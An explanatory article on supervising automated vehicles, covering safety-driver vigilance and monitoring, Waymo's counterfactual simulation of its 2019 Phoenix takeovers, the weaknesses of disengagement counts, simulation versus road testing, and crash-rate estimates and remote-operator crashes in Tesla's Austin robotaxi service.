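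Published accounts by safety drivers are scarce. One driver, whose employer Quartz does not name, described working alone for 10 to 11 hours, sometimes from early evening until well past midnight. The driver could take a break at any time but still found it hard to stay focused with nobody to talk to and little to do except watch the road. At a Waymo meeting about the 2018 crash, someone asked whether drivers were on the road too long and was told that they could take breaks whenever they needed.

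The freedom to take a break helps only drivers who notice that they need one, and Favaro and colleagues accept that vigilance can fall well before a person feels sleepy. In their programme, the employer therefore also offers breaks after poor task results or signs of fatigue on camera. They do not propose a maximum shift length. Shorter shifts would require more drivers and more handovers, and the consortium's practice is to repeat the pre-drive checks and briefing at every change of crew.

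### Cameras and added tasks

A camera can monitor a driver continuously at little cost, and an immediate alert can interrupt a lapse in attention before it causes harm. The consortium also accepts systems without live alerts if someone reviews the recordings periodically. These reviews can reveal a habit of using a phone, but they happen too late to alert a driver who is looking away from a pedestrian.

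The consortium insists that the monitoring system be mature and not under test. According to *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation*, a review by the British transport research company TRL, some camera-based systems are highly developed at detecting fatigue and distraction, but performance across the market is still developing. Even a perfect camera would detect only where drivers are looking and how sleepy they seem, and nearly all the people who crashed in Gothenburg had their eyes on the road.

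Added tasks might reveal more about a driver's state of mind, but they take attention away from the road. Favaro and colleagues rely on research suggesting that people perform best with a moderate workload, and on experiments in which such tasks improved driving. The benefit was short-lived, so Waymo repeats the tasks. The results of Parasuraman and colleagues, however, are a reason not to give supervisors a second task.

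Waymo tries to limit the distraction from its questions by asking them aloud and letting drivers ignore them whenever safety requires. This creates a smaller problem, because the software may not distinguish a driver who ignores two questions at a difficult junction from one who is falling asleep. Support staff could then call while the driver is still handling the junction. To prevent this, the system would need to recognise that the driver was busy.

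### Hands, pedals and takeover controls

The consortium suggests warning drivers whose hands are not on or near the wheel. A driver who saves half a second by having a hand in position gains about 10 metres at 45 mph. But having a hand in position helps only once the driver has decided to act, and holding the wheel did not prevent crashes in Gothenburg.

A driver who keeps a hand or foot in position can also switch off the automation by accident, as in Waymo's 2018 crash. Engineers can require a firmer push or a longer press, but this delays drivers who need to take control. Favaro and colleagues point out that a fixed delay or threshold may not work in every safety-relevant situation.

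Waymo's remedy is to alert the driver again if the car has switched to manual control and the driver does not seem to be driving. If there is still no response, the system may notify support staff. It can take account of the car's speed and how the driver took over, and skip the alert in an emergency, when it would only distract. This should help a driver who is awake and has bumped a pedal. It might not have saved the sleeping driver in 2018, who had already missed two alerts and was seconds from the median, leaving support staff no time to help. A car that kept driving itself until it detected an alert driver would have protected him better, but the same feature could be dangerous when the software is steering towards a hazard.

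Koopman wants the emergency stop button and all other takeover functions to meet ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for safety-critical electronics. The rest of the prototype need not meet it during testing, since much of it is unfinished. The takeover functions need to meet it because a driver who brakes and finds the automation still controlling the car has no other fallback. Meeting the standard adds engineering work before the first road test, but driver training is of little use without reliable takeover controls.

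### FiveAI's safety case in London

FiveAI, a British developer, dealt with several of these choices in its 2019 trials in south London. TRL's *StreetWise* (2019) is a public summary of the safety case. FiveAI's modified Ford Mondeos drove a route of about 7 miles between Croydon and Bromley, with speed limits of 30 mph or less. The company planned to carry invited passengers.

FiveAI's safety case describes the driver as the "primary mitigation" for the risks of automated driving. The driver must take over when conditions fall outside the operational design domain or when the car behaves incorrectly within it. A test engineer in the passenger seat monitors whether the system is working properly and tells the driver to disengage it if something is wrong. The driver could not do this technical job without looking away from the road. Favaro and colleagues, by contrast, mainly assess the second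 person as a monitor of the driver's fatigue.

FiveAI had safeguards besides the driver. It kept the Mondeo's own safety features working during automated driving, whereas Uber had disabled the Volvo's. FiveAI tested new features on a track before using them on the road. TRL and the insurer Direct Line assessed changes to the system before road testing, and FiveAI's incident plan allowed for grounding the entire fleet.

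The safety case lists driver impairment and distraction among the main risks. FiveAI responded with limits on driving time, an accredited advanced driving course, and assessments of each driver's performance and workload. The public summary does not give the time limits or the assessment results, or mention a camera facing the driver, so outsiders cannot tell how well FiveAI solved the problem. TRL also wrote the safety case that it was meant to assess independently. Direct Line was a partner in the project too, but as the insurer it had a financial reason to be strict.

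### What researchers have measured

In the Sydney study by Gerling Konrad and colleagues, all seven participants showed regular attention on their first lap. Four had low attention on the second lap and three on the third. Only two kept regular attention throughout.

Growing trust in the car may explain the decline, but five of the ten low-attention laps came from one person, who drove seven. Attention was classed as low when the driver's head turned towards relatively few of the nearby vehicles and pedestrians, including stationary vehicles. The software grouped laps by comparing them with each other, and the study did not test whether anyone had missed a hazard. Drivers who had learned the junction may have needed to turn their heads less. The system also ignored eye movements and drowsiness, so its scores are not yet a sound basis for taking someone off duty.

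Waymo's programme could produce better evidence, because it collects self-ratings, camera alerts, remote ratings and task results from the same drivers. Favaro and colleagues suggest using the self-ratings to check the cameras, but publish no results. They acknowledge that most research on these methods involved other kinds of work, and that more research is needed to validate them for people supervising automation. For now, the programme relies on several overlapping methods in case one fails.

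Overlapping monitoring methods work best when they have different weaknesses. Self-ratings, cameras and remote raters are all used mainly to detect sleepiness, so a driver who is wide awake but trusts the car too much could pass all three, and might also correctly answer every question asked in the car. Researchers have measured some effects on alertness, but developers still have to assume that more alert drivers will correct more of the car's mistakes, and assume how many more.

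In a related criticism, Koopman calls J3018 "a bit light" on measuring whether the driver reduces the risk. He thinks companies should monitor this directly instead of assuming that training is enough. They could do so by staging failures, but the consortium rules this out on public roads, where a failure the driver misses could kill someone, and drivers on a track or in a simulator are more likely to expect trouble.

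## What supervised miles reveal: Waymo's Phoenix record for 2019

Waymo estimated what its safety drivers prevented during a full year of supervised driving around Phoenix, Arizona, by simulating what would have happened without each takeover. This method avoids staging failures on public roads, which would be unsafe. The study by Schwall and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, lists every contact between a Waymo car and anything else, however slight, and every contact that would have followed, according to simulation, if the safety driver had not taken over.

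### From a takeover to a software test

After a takeover, engineers replay the vehicle's log and simulate the next few seconds as if the ADS had stayed in control. They look for near misses as well as collisions. If the simulated car did something wrong, they can change the software and rerun the scene to see whether the change helps. They then add the scene to a library for testing later versions.

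Waymo also re-simulates whole past drives with new software, which is much faster than driving the miles again. But in its 2020 account of its safety methods, Waymo considers supervised driving more credible than these re-simulations, because the software being tested controls a real car nearly all the time and engineers have to simulate only what follows a takeover.

One of Waymo's libraries of test scenarios covers emergencies in which another road user does something surprising and the car must brake or swerve at once. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022), the scenarios come from human crashes and near-crashes, Waymo's own test driving and experts' knowledge of the system and the area. Waymo compares the software with a model of a sober driver whose eyes are always on the danger, a standard that no real driver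 meets all the time. It wants results within several weeks of choosing a new software version, so it runs most of the tests in simulation.

Software can pass such a library of tests and still have faults. *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes a "pesticide paradox", in which correcting software until it passes a set of tests removes only the faults those tests can find. The software may still fail in a slightly different scene, and a correction can introduce a new fault. Engineers therefore need new scenes continually, and supervised driving is one source of them.

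### Simulating the drive without the takeover

The counterfactual method has five steps.

1. Engineers give the simulated car the real car's position, heading, speed and acceleration at the moment of the takeover. They feed it the recorded sensor data and let the software drive.
2. They compare the simulated car's path with the recorded paths of everyone else. If the paths never overlap, they count no contact.
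3. If the paths do overlap, they replace the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how that person would have reacted.
4. They check again for contact.
5. If there is still contact, they estimate its severity from what the car hits, how fast and at what angle.

For the Phoenix study, Waymo used the software version that was driving at the time. A newer version would have made the results look better because engineers had already improved it using lessons from the same takeovers.

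Schwall and colleagues explain the third step with their example of the pedestrian near a crosswalk, in which the safety driver takes over from a slowing Waymo and resumes speed. The car behind has no reason to brake, so it keeps its speed too. In the simulation, the Waymo continues to slow, and the car behind, which repeats its recorded motion, drives through it. A real driver would probably have braked, so the engineers need to model that reaction.

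The model driver notices that events differ from what a driver would expect, reacts after a delay, and brakes or swerves within human limits. Waymo calibrated its models on human collisions and near-collisions, and uses different ones for heavy trucks, pedestrians and cyclists. In the published results, each situation produces exactly one reaction.

Giving the simulated driver a fixed reaction time can determine whether a contact is counted. In an invented example, a car follows a Waymo 15 metres behind, both travelling at 30 mph, and both brake equally hard to a stop. The driver behind avoids a collision by reacting within about 1.1 seconds, so a model that fixes the reaction time at 1.0 second never produces a collision, and one that fixes it at 1.3 seconds always does. Because real drivers' reaction times vary, it would be fairer to estimate the probability of a collision, which Schwall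 and colleagues mention as a possible improvement.

The method can also miss contacts. Engineers model a new reaction from another driver only if that driver's recorded path overlaps the simulated car's path. Otherwise they count no contact, even though the driver might have acted differently, and hit the Waymo, if the Waymo had behaved as it did in the simulation.

Developers have since begun to use *world models*, neural networks that generate what a car's sensors would record on a path it never took. Waymo (2026) says it can use one to ask whether its car could safely have driven more confidently instead of yielding. The danger is that the network invents a plausible scene and leaves out what really happened. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, distinguish two calculations:

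direct prediction = P(video | earlier events, new action)

counterfactual prediction = P(video under the new action | earlier events, what actually followed)

Suppose a red car came out of a side street a second after the simulation's starting point. It would have come out whether or not the test car had sped up, so the simulation should include it. A network given only the earlier events has no information about the red car and may generate an empty junction.

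Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simulator, where they could rerun the same events with a different action and see what would have happened. Direct predictions from two world models did not match those outcomes, but giving the models evidence from the rest of the recording corrected much of the error. The test covered only short periods in which other road users did not react, and the results may not hold for Waymo's network. The method used in Phoenix avoids this particular error because it starts from the recorded movements of other road users.

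### The 47 contacts

The data cover 6.1 million supervised miles in 2019 and 65,000 driverless miles between January 2019 and September 2020. Schwall and colleagues count 47 contacts, 18 of them real and 29 simulated.

| Type | Real | Simulated | Usual course of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 | Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in all but one |
| Crossing or turning | 1 | 14 | Another driver failed to give way in 11 |
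| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 | Another vehicle moved into the Waymo's lane in 8 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist | 1 | 2 | The person touched the side of a stationary Waymo |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 | Another vehicle backed into the Waymo at under 3 mph |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 | Another driver was on the wrong side of the road at night |

Waymo expected no injury in 30 of the 47 events. The other 17 fell into the lowest injury class, which means at least a 10 percent chance of a minor injury or worse, and eight of these were serious enough to set off an airbag in one of the vehicles. None reached the two higher classes. The most severe was a simulated crash with a car that turned left across the Waymo vehicle's path.

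Schwall and colleagues emphasise that other road users broke a rule or made an error in nearly all of these events, including the eight most serious. The Waymo's driving may still have contributed. They acknowledge that the three pedestrians and cyclists may not have expected the car to stop as it did. In four simulated crashes, the car was slowing for a right turn when another driver tried to pass it on the right. Whoever was legally at fault, this pattern gives engineers a specific behaviour to work on, and supervised driving is a good way to find such patterns.

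The 46 contacts in supervised driving amount to one every 133,000 miles. This rate is not directly comparable with Templeton's estimate of one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers, because Waymo's count includes touches at under 2 mph that nobody would report, as well as contacts that happened only in simulation.

The sample is also too small to show how often the cars would have had severe crashes. The driverless sample is far smaller, at 65,000 miles. At the supervised rate, the cars would average about half a contact over that distance. They had one, when another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind, which is almost no evidence of whether the cars were safer or more dangerous without a driver.

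### What the takeovers prevented

One of the 18 real contacts happened in driverless operation, which leaves 17 real and 29 simulated contacts in supervised driving, or 46 in all. Based on the simulations, takeovers prevented 27 of the 46, or 59 percent, and made two others milder. In those two, the driver took over but there was a contact anyway, and Schwall and colleagues counted the simulated version because it was more severe.

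The percentage would be higher without the 15 rear-end contacts, 13 of which actually happened. A safety driver waiting at a red light can do little about a car approaching from behind. Of the other 31 contacts, takeovers prevented at least 25, or about 81 percent.

These results depend heavily on the simulation. If other road users would have avoided half of the 27 contacts by themselves, takeovers prevented about 42 percent of the total. If the simulation missed as many contacts as it found, they prevented 74 percent. The simulated head-on crash depends on Waymo's assumption that the oncoming driver was too impaired or tired to react. The Waymo braked to a complete stop, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. Schwall and colleagues have no separate category for contacts that a takeover caused, such as the 2018 collision with a motorcyclist in Mountain View, so the net benefit of intervening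 may be smaller.

Even an exact figure would not give the miss rate in Koopman and Osyk's formula, because that rate concerns the ADS's own dangerous mistakes and most of the hazards in Phoenix came from other people. When a truck ignores a stop sign, an attentive driver can see the danger without having to guess what the software has misunderstood. Silent failures are harder to catch, and there seem to have been few. Waymo found no case, real or simulated, in which its car left the road, hit a fixed object or struck a pedestrian or cyclist. The study is good evidence that safety drivers prevented collisions, but it gives little indication of how they would have coped if the car had kept driving towards someone it had failed to recognise.

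Takeovers that prevented a contact were also rare, at about one every 226,000 miles. A driver covering 100 miles a shift would make one roughly every nine years. No vigilance experiment has come close to reproducing intervals that long.

### Why disengagement counts are a poor safety score

In more than 99.9 percent of disengagements, the simulation produced no contact. If that share applies to the Phoenix drives, the 29 simulated contacts imply more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles. Because so few of them prevented a collision, the total reflects how readily drivers intervened more than how often the car was about to crash.

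The total number of disengagements can be misleading, as a hypothetical comparison of two companies shows. Each company tests its cars for a million miles. Company A's cautious drivers take control 5,000 times, preventing five contacts, and no contacts occur. Company B's drivers wait longer and take control 500 times, preventing three contacts and failing to prevent four. Company B has a tenth of the disengagements, but its software is more dangerous, with seven actual or prevented contacts compared with Company A's five. A company that wants a low total can tell its drivers to wait, which makes the test more dangerous for everyone nearby.

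Routes also distort the count. A car on wide suburban roads meets fewer difficult situations than the same car downtown, and if a developer moves to harder streets to learn more, its rate will probably get worse. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fair comparison requires the same kind of event, the same exposure to risk, similar driving conditions and the same recording method. Disengagement reports from different companies don't reliably meet any of these requirements.

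Companies may not count the same events as disengagements. California's former rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, used the narrow sense of the word, limited to failures and urgent takeovers. Yet when the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explained why it was abolishing the measure in 2026, it described the rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. Since the regulator itself described the definition in two ways, companies probably applied it in several. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* concludes that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

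The replacements that the California DMV proposed include system failures and hard braking. According to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), a braking event counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for half a second or more, on roads with limits of 35 mph or higher. This is an improvement because gentle, precautionary takeovers no longer make a company look bad. But hard braking still depends on the traffic where a company tests, and misjudging a pedestrian might not count as a system failure if all the car's parts work as designed.

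Counting simulated contacts, as Waymo did, comes closer to measuring danger than counting takeovers does, because it leaves out harmless takeovers. But outsiders cannot check the result, because the logs, the software and the models of human reactions all belong to the company reporting on itself.

### Could simulation replace road testing?

Michael DeKort, a former systems engineer with long experience of defence and flight simulation, thinks developers should stop learning from public roads in this way. In an interview with Autocar Pro, he argued that cars travelling with a safety driver, "stumbling on stuff", will never encounter enough dangerous situations to become safe. He also said that handing control to a human is unsafe because the person has too little time to understand what is happening. He wants developers to use aerospace-grade simulation instead, and warned that simulators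 based on video games would give them false confidence.

DeKort had a financial interest in the argument, because he had founded a company, Dactle, to sell the kind of simulation he recommends. He had also won public service awards in 2008 for reporting what he said were serious flaws in equipment that his employer, Lockheed Martin, was installing on US Coast Guard vessels.

The Phoenix record supports him on rare events. Its 6.1 million miles include one encounter with a wrong-way driver that would have ended in contact, and no contact in any of the higher injury classes. A simulator can run thousands of variations on that encounter overnight without endangering anyone. Koopman, Kane and Black add that if there is an almost endless variety of dangerous situations, each of them rare, fixing them one at a time as they appear on the road may hardly improve safety.

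His point about handover is weaker as an objection to safety drivers, because it applies most directly to someone who has stopped paying attention and must suddenly take control. A safety driver is supposed to be watching throughout. The Phoenix takeovers suggest that an attentive driver prevents many collisions, though the Gothenburg experiments show that watching the road is not always enough.

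Hardly anyone disputes that developers need simulation. Waymo was already simulating millions of miles a day in 2020. Stefano Longo, a researcher at Cranfield University whose group DeKort had called reckless, told Autocar Pro that he was not sure DeKort was doing anything different from him. Longo also agreed that a few seconds' notice is not enough for a safe handover. People still disagree about whether simulation is enough without supervised driving, and there are two good reasons to think it is not.

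Engineers have to check a simulator against reality. If simulated brakes work slightly better than real ones, the car will avoid collisions in the simulator that it would have on the road. Other inaccuracies produce false alarms that waste engineers' time. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of such differences between simulation and reality. Only 61 of the studies reported measures from more than one of four areas: what the sensors perceive, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves and whether the outcome is safe. A simulated street can seem realistic by one of these measures and still lead the car to a different decision than a real street would.

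Developers can do part of this checking on a closed track, as Waymo does for hard braking. They can also collect much of their data on rare events from ordinary cars with human drivers, as Koopman, Kane and Black point out, which is a real concession to DeKort. But automated cars create situations that human drivers do not. The pedestrians and cyclists who touched a stationary Waymo were reacting, at least in part, to how it had stopped. A developer eventually has to test an ADS around other people to learn how they respond to it.

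The other reason is that a simulator tests only the situations that people or software have put into it. Even a perfect simulator would not show engineers which rare events matter. World models ease this problem because they are trained on far more video than a fleet could record. Waymo built its own on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind, and has used it to generate a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Engineers still have to decide which scenes to test and what the car should do in them.

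Two months after Waymo published its simulation of a flooded cul-de-sac, one of its empty driverless cars came to a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator. The subsequent recall covered 3,791 vehicles, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. Waymo has not said whether it had tested the software on similar simulated floods, but its ability to simulate them did not ensure that the car would stop at the flooded road.

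Supervised driving had not led to a fix either, and it can miss much more ordinary situations. In 2025, driverless Waymos slowed or stopped for school buses with their stop arms out, then drove past them. Waymo updated the software on 17 November, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that month, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. The NTSB is investigating another incident, which happened on 12 January 2026.

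These failures count equally against relying on road miles alone and relying on simulation alone. They also show how a safety driver can help when both have missed a problem. An attentive driver would probably have braked at the water's edge or behind the school bus, and engineers could have studied the same mistake from the takeover log.

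## Tesla's safety monitors in Austin

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Y cars, and carried paying passengers from the start. Only people Tesla had invited could ride at first, but later anyone in the city could book through its app, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Tesla usually put its safety monitor in the front passenger seat. Waymo's Phoenix drivers, by contrast, sat at the wheel, and the company later published an estimate of what their takeovers had prevented.

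### What a monitor could do

A monitor could stop the car or ask a remote team for help, but had no steering wheel or pedals. Stopping is often enough to avoid danger. In July 2025 a monitor had to intervene at a railroad crossing, according to a rider's post cited in Fortune (2025). Stopping before the tracks removes that danger, whichever seat the monitor is in. If the monitor acts early enough, stopping also works when the car is about to run a red light or has not recognised a pedestrian.

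Avoiding other hazards requires someone who can steer or accelerate. Soon after the launch, NHTSA contacted Tesla about videos of robotaxis braking suddenly and driving on the wrong side of the road. A car that stops on the wrong side is still in the path of oncoming traffic, and a car that stops on railroad tracks may be in more danger than before. A monitor also cannot drive the car away from a truck reversing towards it.

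Stopping in a traffic lane can be dangerous. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal American crashes in which customers' Teslas were stationary in traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. In its reports, Tesla redacted the reasons the cars were stationary.

Tesla employees do sit at the wheel in some vehicles. In August 2026, Tesla had roughly 657 Model Ys with safety drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area (Alvarez, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*). The Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built two-seat robotaxi, has no steering wheel or pedals, but supervised versions have both (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Their supervisors can take over the driving, as an ordinary safety driver can.

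ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble* explains that moving the supervisor to the passenger seat brought the Austin service under NHTSA's crash-reporting rules for higher levels of automation. Tesla had previously reported mainly crashes involving driver assistance in customers' cars.

### How critics reached one crash per 57,000 miles

Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes by mid-January 2026 and 17 by March. The newest count, from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* in Brad Munchen's newsletter Motorhead (2026), is 43 crashes from July 2025 to September 2026, 19 with a monitor in the car and 24 without.

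Tesla did not publish a mileage total for each date in the crash data, so outsiders estimated the totals. The table shows three of their estimates for the monitored service.

| Period since launch | Crashes | Estimated miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| First months | 4 | 250,000 | 62,500 |
| To November 2025 | 9 | 500,000 | 55,000 |
| To mid-January 2026 | 14 | 800,000 | 57,000 |

The figure in the last row became the best known. Fortune (2026) credits it to Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles. Gioino (2026) explains that the fleet had driven about 700,000 paid miles through November, and that the estimate assumes it had passed 800,000 by mid-January. Dividing 800,000 by 14 gives about 57,000.

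This probably makes the crash rate look somewhat too high. If the fleet had continued at its average pace since June, it would have reached about 900,000 miles by mid-January, or one crash per 64,000 miles. A bigger problem is that the estimate counts only paid miles, while the 14 crashes include some in cars without passengers. If empty driving added 50% to that estimate, a figure made up for illustration, the rate would be one crash per 86,000 miles.

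The earlier estimate has a similar weakness. It assumed 500,000 miles through November, but Tesla's later figure of 700,000 would give one crash per 78,000 miles. The rate in the table therefore looks steady partly because the mileage estimates are inconsistent.

### Comparing the cars with human drivers

Critics compared the Austin figure with several estimates for human drivers. TechSpot and Templeton both use one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, or about one every 200,000 miles including unreported crashes. Tesla's benchmark is one minor collision every 229,000 miles and one major collision every 699,000 miles, according to TechRadar's *Tesla hails the arrival of its first Cybercab*. The table applies the three most relevant figures to 800,000 miles of driving.

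| Human benchmark | Miles per crash | Expected crashes | Austin's 14 crashes compared with this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes | 500,000 | 1.6 | 8.8 times as many |
| Tesla's figure for minor collisions | 229,000 | 3.5 | 4 times as many |
| Estimate including unreported crashes | 200,000 | 4 | 3.5 times as many |

The first row is the least fair to Tesla because companies have to tell NHTSA about contacts that would rarely lead anyone to call the police. Tesla reported five crashes for December and January. One car backed into a pole or tree at 1 mph, and another backed into a fixed object at 2 mph. In the other three, a car drove straight into a fixed object at 17 mph, a robotaxi and a heavy truck collided at 4 mph, and a bus and a stationary robotaxi collided. Tesla's figure for minor collisions is a better match, but even that might leave out a 1 mph bump.

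Adjusting for fault is harder. Other drivers caused many of the crashes, often by hitting a stationary Tesla. But the human benchmarks also include crashes in which the driver was blameless, so removing such crashes only from Tesla's total would make the comparison unfair.

National averages also include long stretches of highway, where drivers usually have fewer minor collisions per mile than they do among parked cars and junctions. Austin's robotaxis drove much of the time on city streets, which probably explains some of the gap.

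Waymo's Phoenix record may be a better comparison because it includes every contact, however slight. In 6.1 million supervised miles, Waymo's cars had 17 real contacts, or one per 359,000 miles, about a sixth of the rate estimated for Tesla. This comparison is also imperfect, because suburban Phoenix is easier to drive in than much of Austin, Waymo had been developing its system for a decade, and its safety drivers could steer and brake.

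The claim that Tesla's cars crashed four times as often as human drivers is therefore too precise. But with 14 crashes, the fleet would have had to drive about 3.2 million miles, four times its estimated mileage, to match Tesla's own benchmark for minor collisions. Miles missing from the estimate are unlikely to explain so large a gap on their own.

### The crashes that monitors prevented

These figures reflect the combined performance of the car and the monitor. If a monitor stops a robotaxi just before it hits a cyclist, there is no crash to count. Monitors may have prevented one crash or a hundred beyond the fourteen counted, and outsiders cannot tell which without records of the interventions and simulations of what would have happened without them.

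In Phoenix, takeovers prevented an estimated 59 percent of the contacts that would otherwise have happened. If Austin's monitors had been as effective, the same cars would have crashed about 34 times without them, or once every 23,000 miles. This shows how much monitors could lower the number of recorded crashes, but it is not an estimate for Tesla, because a monitor who can only stop the car has fewer ways to prevent a crash.

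Electrek wrote in January 2026 that a crash every 55,000 miles with a monitor aboard was "not robotaxi-ready". If monitors sometimes prevent crashes, removing them from the same cars on the same roads should make crashes more frequent. Monitors may also cause some crashes, for instance by stopping suddenly in front of another vehicle, but removing them would reduce crashes only if they cause more than they prevent, which seems unlikely.

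The inference is weaker as a forecast, because a company can remove monitors first on easier roads or after improving the software. The driverless cars may then crash less often than the monitored ones did, even if the monitors had been preventing crashes.

### What the redacted reports had left out

For almost a year, Tesla withheld its descriptions of these crashes as confidential business information, arguing that disclosure would harm it financially. It was the only company to redact every narrative in its reports on automated driving systems, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). Dan O'Dowd, who founded the campaign group The Dawn Project, told reporters that Tesla was "terrified of the public learning how defective its software is".

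In May 2026, Tesla released the descriptions of all 17 crashes, which made the company look less at fault. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) summarises them as mostly low-speed incidents, such as scraped curbs and clipped mirrors, along with cases where another vehicle hit a stopped Tesla. Electrek, a frequent critic of Tesla, agreed that other drivers had caused most of the crashes. O'Dowd's accusation therefore looks overstated.

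But the descriptions also revealed that remote employees had been driving in two of the crashes, both with a monitor aboard and no passengers. The first was in July 2025, when a robotaxi stopped on a street and would not move forward. The monitor asked for help, and a remote operator took control, sped up, turned left, mounted the curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. WIRED's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* reports that the monitor had minor injuries.

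In January 2026, another monitor asked for help with navigation. A remote operator then drove the car straight into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph, scraping the fender and a tyre.

Accounts differ on where the monitors were sitting. WIRED puts them in the passenger seat, while TechCrunch's *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026) puts them behind the wheel. Their position affects how much blame they might share. A monitor behind the wheel could have tried to brake when the car headed for the fence, but one in the passenger seat could at most have signaled the car to stop, and might reasonably have trusted the remote operator to see the obstacle.

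Tesla limits remote driving to 10 mph and uses it to move a stuck car without waiting for someone to reach it. The goal is sensible because a robotaxi blocking a street is also a hazard, but a remote driver depends on cameras and a mobile connection. Noah Goodall, an independent researcher, told WIRED that the crashes raised questions about how much the operators could see and how long the signal was delayed. At 9 mph, a car travels about two metres during a half-second delay.

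Waymo's remote staff normally advise the car but don't drive it. In February 2026 the company told a US senator that specially trained staff could move a stuck vehicle forward at 2 mph, but had never done so outside training. Motorhead looked at more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, and found none that described a person driving remotely.

Tesla has since reported three more remote-driving crashes, bringing the total to five. In one of them, in Houston in May 2026, an operator hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph while trying to get a car out of a dead-end road. Crash reports include only the remote interventions that ended in a collision, so Electrek's observation that every reported intervention ended in one is not evidence of how often remote driving goes wrong. To calculate a rate, outsiders would also need the number of times operators moved a car safely,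 which Tesla does not disclose.

The five crashes show that some of Tesla's reports are poor evidence of how its software performs. Tesla recorded its automated system as engaged in all five, although a person was driving. In two of the reports, Tesla did not list a remote operator in the field for the driver, so only the written description showed who was in control.

### Rides without monitors

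Tesla tested cars with nobody aboard in December 2025. On 22 January 2026 it began offering rides without monitors in some of its cars and kept monitors in the rest. Ashok Elluswamy, its head of AI, wrote that only "a few" vehicles had no monitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026).

Growth was slow at first. In May, Tesla had fewer than 100 robotaxis in Austin, Dallas and Houston, and fewer than half of them seemed to run without a monitor. Later that month, Robotaxi Tracker, a website that combines riders' sightings with public records, counted 20 unsupervised robotaxis, according to Feedbagel's *Tesla Robotaxis involved in two low-speed crashes while under remote teleoperator control*.

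The fleet grew much faster from August. Robotaxi Tracker listed 143 Teslas in Austin that month, and *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the whole fleet there appeared to be running without monitors. The Cybercab joined the service on 3 September. By late November, Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas, but riders had seen only 518 on the road, according to *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026). Registrations are therefore a poor measure of how many cars are in service.

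Tesla's main public argument for removing the monitors is the safety record of the cars that run without them. In July, it reported more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The claim depends on what counts as notable. Tesla had already reported the Houston crash and one in Dallas, where a driverless car turned into a parking lot and hit a metal chain across the entrance at 5 mph. Neither crash was serious, but a monitored car in Austin had made the same mistake eight months earlier, so Tesla had evidently not fully fixed the problem before it removed the monitors.

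Motorhead counts 24 driverless crashes from May to September 2026, over nearly 2 million driverless miles since January. That is about one crash every 80,000 miles, a lower rate than the estimate for the monitored service. The figures published so far do not support the prediction that the crash rate would rise without monitors.

They do not refute it either, because the two fleets drove in different conditions. As of July, Tesla still kept an employee in the car on higher-speed routes, and its software had changed. The monitored estimate also uses paid miles, while the driverless one seems to include all miles, which makes the driverless cars look better.

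Crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. The fleet was also driving much further, though Motorhead treats the rise as a sign that the service was becoming less safe. By late July the fleet had covered 380,000 driverless miles with about nine crashes, or one every 42,000 miles. Over the next 1.6 million miles or so it had about 15, or one every 107,000. The crash rate therefore appears to have fallen, although there were few crashes and the crash and mileage figures do not cover exactly the same dates.

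Most of the reported crashes seem to have been minor. In both of the June crashes in Tesla's monthly reports, another driver hit a stationary robotaxi. A crash reported as causing an injury can also be fairly mild. In Dallas in September, a robotaxi drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and one of its two riders said they had sought medical care, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. Two million miles is far too little driving to estimate how often the cars would kill someone.

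Critics also object to Tesla's technology and its incentives. Its cars rely on cameras and lack the lidar that many competitors use. Elon Musk, its chief executive, has a pay package worth up to $1 trillion, with targets that include a million robotaxis in operation. Both points are reasons to want evidence that outsiders can check, though neither proves that Tesla removed its monitors too early.

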